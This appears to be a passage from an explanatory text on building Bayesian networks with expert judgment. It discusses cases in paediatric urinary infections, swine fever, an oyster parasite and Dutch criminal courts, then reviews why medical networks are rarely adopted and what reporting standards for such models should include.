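### Urinary infections: when a full Delphi is unnecessary

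Some of the same researchers worked on an easier problem, diagnosing urinary infections at a children's hospital in Perth. A young child with a suspected infection may need antibiotics before the laboratory has grown bacteria from the urine, and samples from small children are often contaminated. *Urinary tract infections in children* (Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues, 2022) describes the network they built to help emergency doctors with the diagnosis. A core team drew a first graph, and specialists in emergency medicine, kidney disease, microbiology and other fields then corrected and extended it.

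The specialists found many of the links uncontroversial because they connected events that people can see happening one after another, so the team decided that a moderated discussion was enough, without a full Delphi process. Anonymity matters less when anyone in the room can point to the evidence for a link than when experts are arguing about processes that nobody can observe directly, as the COVID-19 experts were.

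The data show why the arrows matter. The laboratory grew *E. coli*, the most common cause, in 21% of episodes among children who had already taken antibiotics and 52% among those who had not. Antibiotics can suppress bacteria in the sample without curing the infection, so a negative result is weaker evidence after treatment, and using the same false-negative rate for every child would be inaccurate.

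The team simplified the experts' graph and estimated most of its tables from 431 episodes. For quantities that nobody can observe, such as the infection itself, they relied partly on the experts' numbers. The finished network had an AUC of 0.86 for predicting whether *E. coli* would grow. Its average log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, was 0.48. Giving every child a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

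These figures are a limited guide to treatment decisions because the study included only children whose doctors had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors deciding whether to prescribe them also see children who seem less ill. The network was trained without data from such children, so it might overestimate their risk. It also predicted a laboratory result, which is not the same as an infection.

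Ramsay and colleagues demonstrated the network on three hypothetical patients and asked the clinicians to review its predictions. The researchers did not rank treatments by expected utility or test whether doctors prescribed better using the network.

### Swine fever: the same order, different numbers

Classical swine fever spreads quickly between farms, and its early signs resemble those of other diseases. Dutch researchers built a network to warn vets of a possible outbreak. It had 32 variables and more than 1,100 probabilities, all of which came from a single Dutch expert. The system was meant for the whole of the European Union, so the researchers wanted to know whether experts elsewhere would give similar numbers. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, in *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, report what 38 pig experts and vets in six other countries said about some of them:

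| Probability of | Dutch expert | Average of the others | Range of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, with swine fever alone | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.15–0.95 |
| Tear marks, with an intestinal infection too | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15–0.85 |
| Tear marks, with a respiratory infection too | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.10–1.00 |
| Tear marks, with both infections too | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.20–1.00 |
| Snivelling, with an upper airway infection | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26–1.00 |
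| Snivelling, without one | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05–0.96 |

The experts agreed much more on which probability was higher. Medical knowledge suggests that the four probabilities of tear marks should rise or stay level from the top of the table to the bottom. Of the 29 experts who gave all four numbers, 18 (62%) kept to this order. Four different numbers written down at random would follow it only once in 24 attempts. For snivelling, 28 of 29 experts (97%) gave the higher probability to pigs with an airway infection, while guessing would be right half the time.

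Some of the spread in the experts' probabilities may come from how they were questioned. In one country, the average probabilities for tear marks were far below those elsewhere. The experts there said their country had no swine fever, and a recording suggested that the moderator's translation had led some of them to give the probability of *no* tear marks. The Dutch expert had worked on the network for more than two years, while the others answered a few of its questions in a single day.

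Van der Gaag and colleagues conclude that qualitative judgments are more robust than numbers and recommend agreeing on the order before asking for the numbers. This is sensible, but a shared order is not enough for a decision. The experts all agree that snivelling makes an airway infection more likely, but they disagree on how much. Snivelling multiplies the odds of infection by 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 according to the Dutch expert's figures, and by about 2.5 according to the other experts' averages. If a pig had a 0.1 probability of infection beforehand, snivelling would raise it to 0.69 using the Dutch expert's figures and 0.22 using the other experts' averages.

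The foreign experts also did not draw or check any arrows. Their answers support the view that people are surer of qualitative claims than of numbers, but not the narrower claim that people agree about which variables are independent. The warning system was still under development, so there was no record of vets acting on its advice.

A project on an oyster parasite in New Zealand treated numbers and arrows differently from the start. Hanea, Hilton and colleagues (2022), in *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, obtained more than 100 numbers from field data and from a formal procedure like the one for British pollinators, and the analysts combined the experts' answers by formula. For the structure, the team held workshops and aimed for consensus because, they argued, qualitative judgments can't be combined mathematically. That claim is too strong,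 since several algorithms for merging graphs exist, but it does describe what people do. None of the teams in these cases merged rival experts' graphs by formula or averaged expected utilities over them. They talked until they had one graph, and either included the doubtful arrows or left them out.

### Why few medical networks reach the clinic

Researchers have built many Bayesian networks for medicine, and reviewers have looked for signs that doctors use them. In *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2020) screened 3,810 papers and examined 123 from 2012 to 2018 in detail. Their earlier preliminary review had found negligible clinical adoption. *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020), a companion review organized by medical condition, also found that adoption in practice did not match the strong research interest.

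Kyrimi and colleagues distinguish an accurate network from a useful one. A useful network must also address a question important enough to justify the clinician's time, use logic that clinicians find credible, work on new data, have a suitable interface and be able to change patient care. Most research effort goes into accuracy. The urinary infection network, for instance, did well on data from the hospital where the team built it, but a second hospital would need to know whether it works on other children.

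Researchers have suggested several reasons for the lack of adoption. Ramsay and colleagues think many predictive models fail because they come with no explanation of their results and because the builders did not involve the users. They also blame poor documentation of how the networks were built. Drury and colleagues cite inadequate data as a major barrier in medical research. Expert judgment can fill the gaps, and often does in other fields. In one review they cite, 59 of 69 networks for environmental risk used it for at least some of the numbers.

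Another obstacle is deciding how high the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should be before doctors in intensive care act. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* treats this as an ethical question as well as a statistical one, and suggests that each unit may need to agree on a threshold. If the network has no utilities, whoever is on duty has to choose the threshold. The council based its threshold of 0.5 on its costs, and a hospital would similarly have to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of needless treatment.

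These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from people who build networks. Asking clinicians why they did not use a network they were offered would be a better test. The reviews may also undercount networks in use, because a hospital or company can use one without publishing anything about it. Kyrimi and colleagues also excluded the simplest type of network, in which every finding depends only on the diagnosis, and simple tools may be the easiest to adopt.

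### Whole criminal cases in Dutch courts

Dutch courts provide a clearer record, because judges have to give reasons. In three criminal cases decided in 2015 and 2016, one side presented a Bayesian model of all the evidence, twice for the prosecution and once for the defence. All three courts declined to use the analysis and expressed concern about the method's reliability. Hampson and van Leeuwen describe these cases in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases* and note that the analyst in two of them used a related technique, "linear Bayes", rather than a Bayesian network.

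Critics of such models ask where the numbers come from. A laboratory can count how often its test gives a false positive, but there are no frequency data on whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime. An exact-looking result may rest on guesses and still impress judges who have no training in probability. Judges who rely on the modeller may also hand over part of their task of weighing the evidence. Modellers have no standard method, so two of them may produce different networks for the same case. In court, each side has an interest in choosing a modeller whose assumptions suit it, which makes these problems worse.

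Defenders reply that judges can reach a verdict in the usual way and then use a network to help check whether they overlooked a dependence or made an error in probability. If the network is a graph without numbers, no one has to explain where the numbers come from.

Hampson and van Leeuwen tested this on the verdict in a supermarket robbery, where the conviction rested on many weak pieces of evidence, such as camera footage, witnesses and phone data. Each of them independently drew a graph of the verdict and only then added numbers:

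| | First modeller | Second modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Standard patterns for types of evidence | A story of the events |
| Nodes before and after adding numbers | 23, 24 | 52, 52 |
| Arrows before and after adding numbers | 29, 25 | 57, 56 |
| Total hours | 3.1 | 9.5 |

The graphs without numbers showed some gaps in the verdict. For example, the court seemed to assume that a car on camera was the defendant's without asking how common such cars were. Neither modeller found an error in probability, possibly because the court made none.

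However, both modellers found problems in their graphs when they filled in the tables. The first realised that whether the robber's gun was gold needed its own node, and removed an arrow between two eyewitnesses. The second renamed, redefined or replaced 18 of 52 variables. Both attributed these changes to working on the numbers, not to the extra time. This weakens the defenders' reply, because leaving out the numbers avoids the critics' main objection but also removes much of the check on the graph. It also complicates the advice to agree on a structure before asking for probabilities. It might help the council's experts to fill in a few trial rows of each table before they declare the graph finished.

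The different sizes of the two graphs are harder to interpret because the modellers chose their own variables and used different methods, and the first had a free version of the software that limited the size of the network. Hampson and van Leeuwen were the only participants, and they leave open whether independent modellers would reach similar conclusions about a case. The second modeller needed 5.5 hours just to read the case and draw the graph, which may be too long for judges checking a verdict.

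### Reporting standards and the missing decision

Checking a network requires knowing how it was built. Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, propose a checklist like those medical journals require for trials. They began with eight features they considered essential, such as the choice of variables and the source of the arrows. They revised the list after comparing it with 15 published papers, some of them their own, and turned it into an online questionnaire. Eleven experienced modellers gave feedback. The questionnaire takes about 20 minutes and has four parts: general information, structure, parameters and evaluation.

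The team then applied it to 15 papers, five of which they had also used to design it. All the papers stated the network's purpose, but only about half described it well. About 70% defined the nodes, and only half made clear whether the arrows stood for causes. Experts had helped to build about two thirds of the structures. Of those papers, 70% gave some details of how the experts had worked, and half of these gave good detail. Few papers provided the network online. The sample is small, so these percentages represent only a handful of papers.

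The experiments left open how much graphs vary between equally qualified people, and better reports would help answer this. Barons and colleagues say that, in their experience, groups with the same balance of expertise often produce similar descriptions of a system. Other researchers could check this if more teams published their variables and first drafts and described their experts. The COVID-19 team set a good example by publishing definitions of its variables and describing the models it had abandoned. Most authors have little reason to write up a failed project, so published cases probably make the method look easier than it is.

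The checklist has no questions specific to decision networks (also called influence diagrams). Barons and colleagues left them out to keep the checklist short and hope to extend it later. For decision support, a report should also list the options, the utilities, the ranking, what people chose and what happened. The cases above are evidence that specialists can build a network together in a few hours each, and they show that unseen mechanisms and vague definitions cause more trouble than the direction of arrows. None of them compares the decisions people made with those they would have made without a network.

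A single good or bad outcome cannot fill that gap. If the council uses Graph A and issues a notice after two positive tests, the water will turn out to be clean 31% of the time, even if the graph and all its numbers are right. A longer record is more informative. Suppose the council later learned the true state of the water for ten days with two positive tests, and it had been contaminated on seven. That result would be about 16 times as probable under Graph A as under Graph B.

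This would help to settle which graph is right, but not whether the network improved the council's choices. To test that, each member could write down their own choice before seeing the ranking. A notice does not change the state of the water, so once the members knew that state, they could calculate the loss from either choice. Over the ten days above, the total loss would have been 500 if the council had always issued a notice and 700 if it had never issued one.

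Doctors cannot make the same comparison, because they cannot see how a treated child would have fared without treatment. They would need a trial that randomly assigns some clinics to use the network and measures children's health and antibiotic use as well as diagnostic accuracy.
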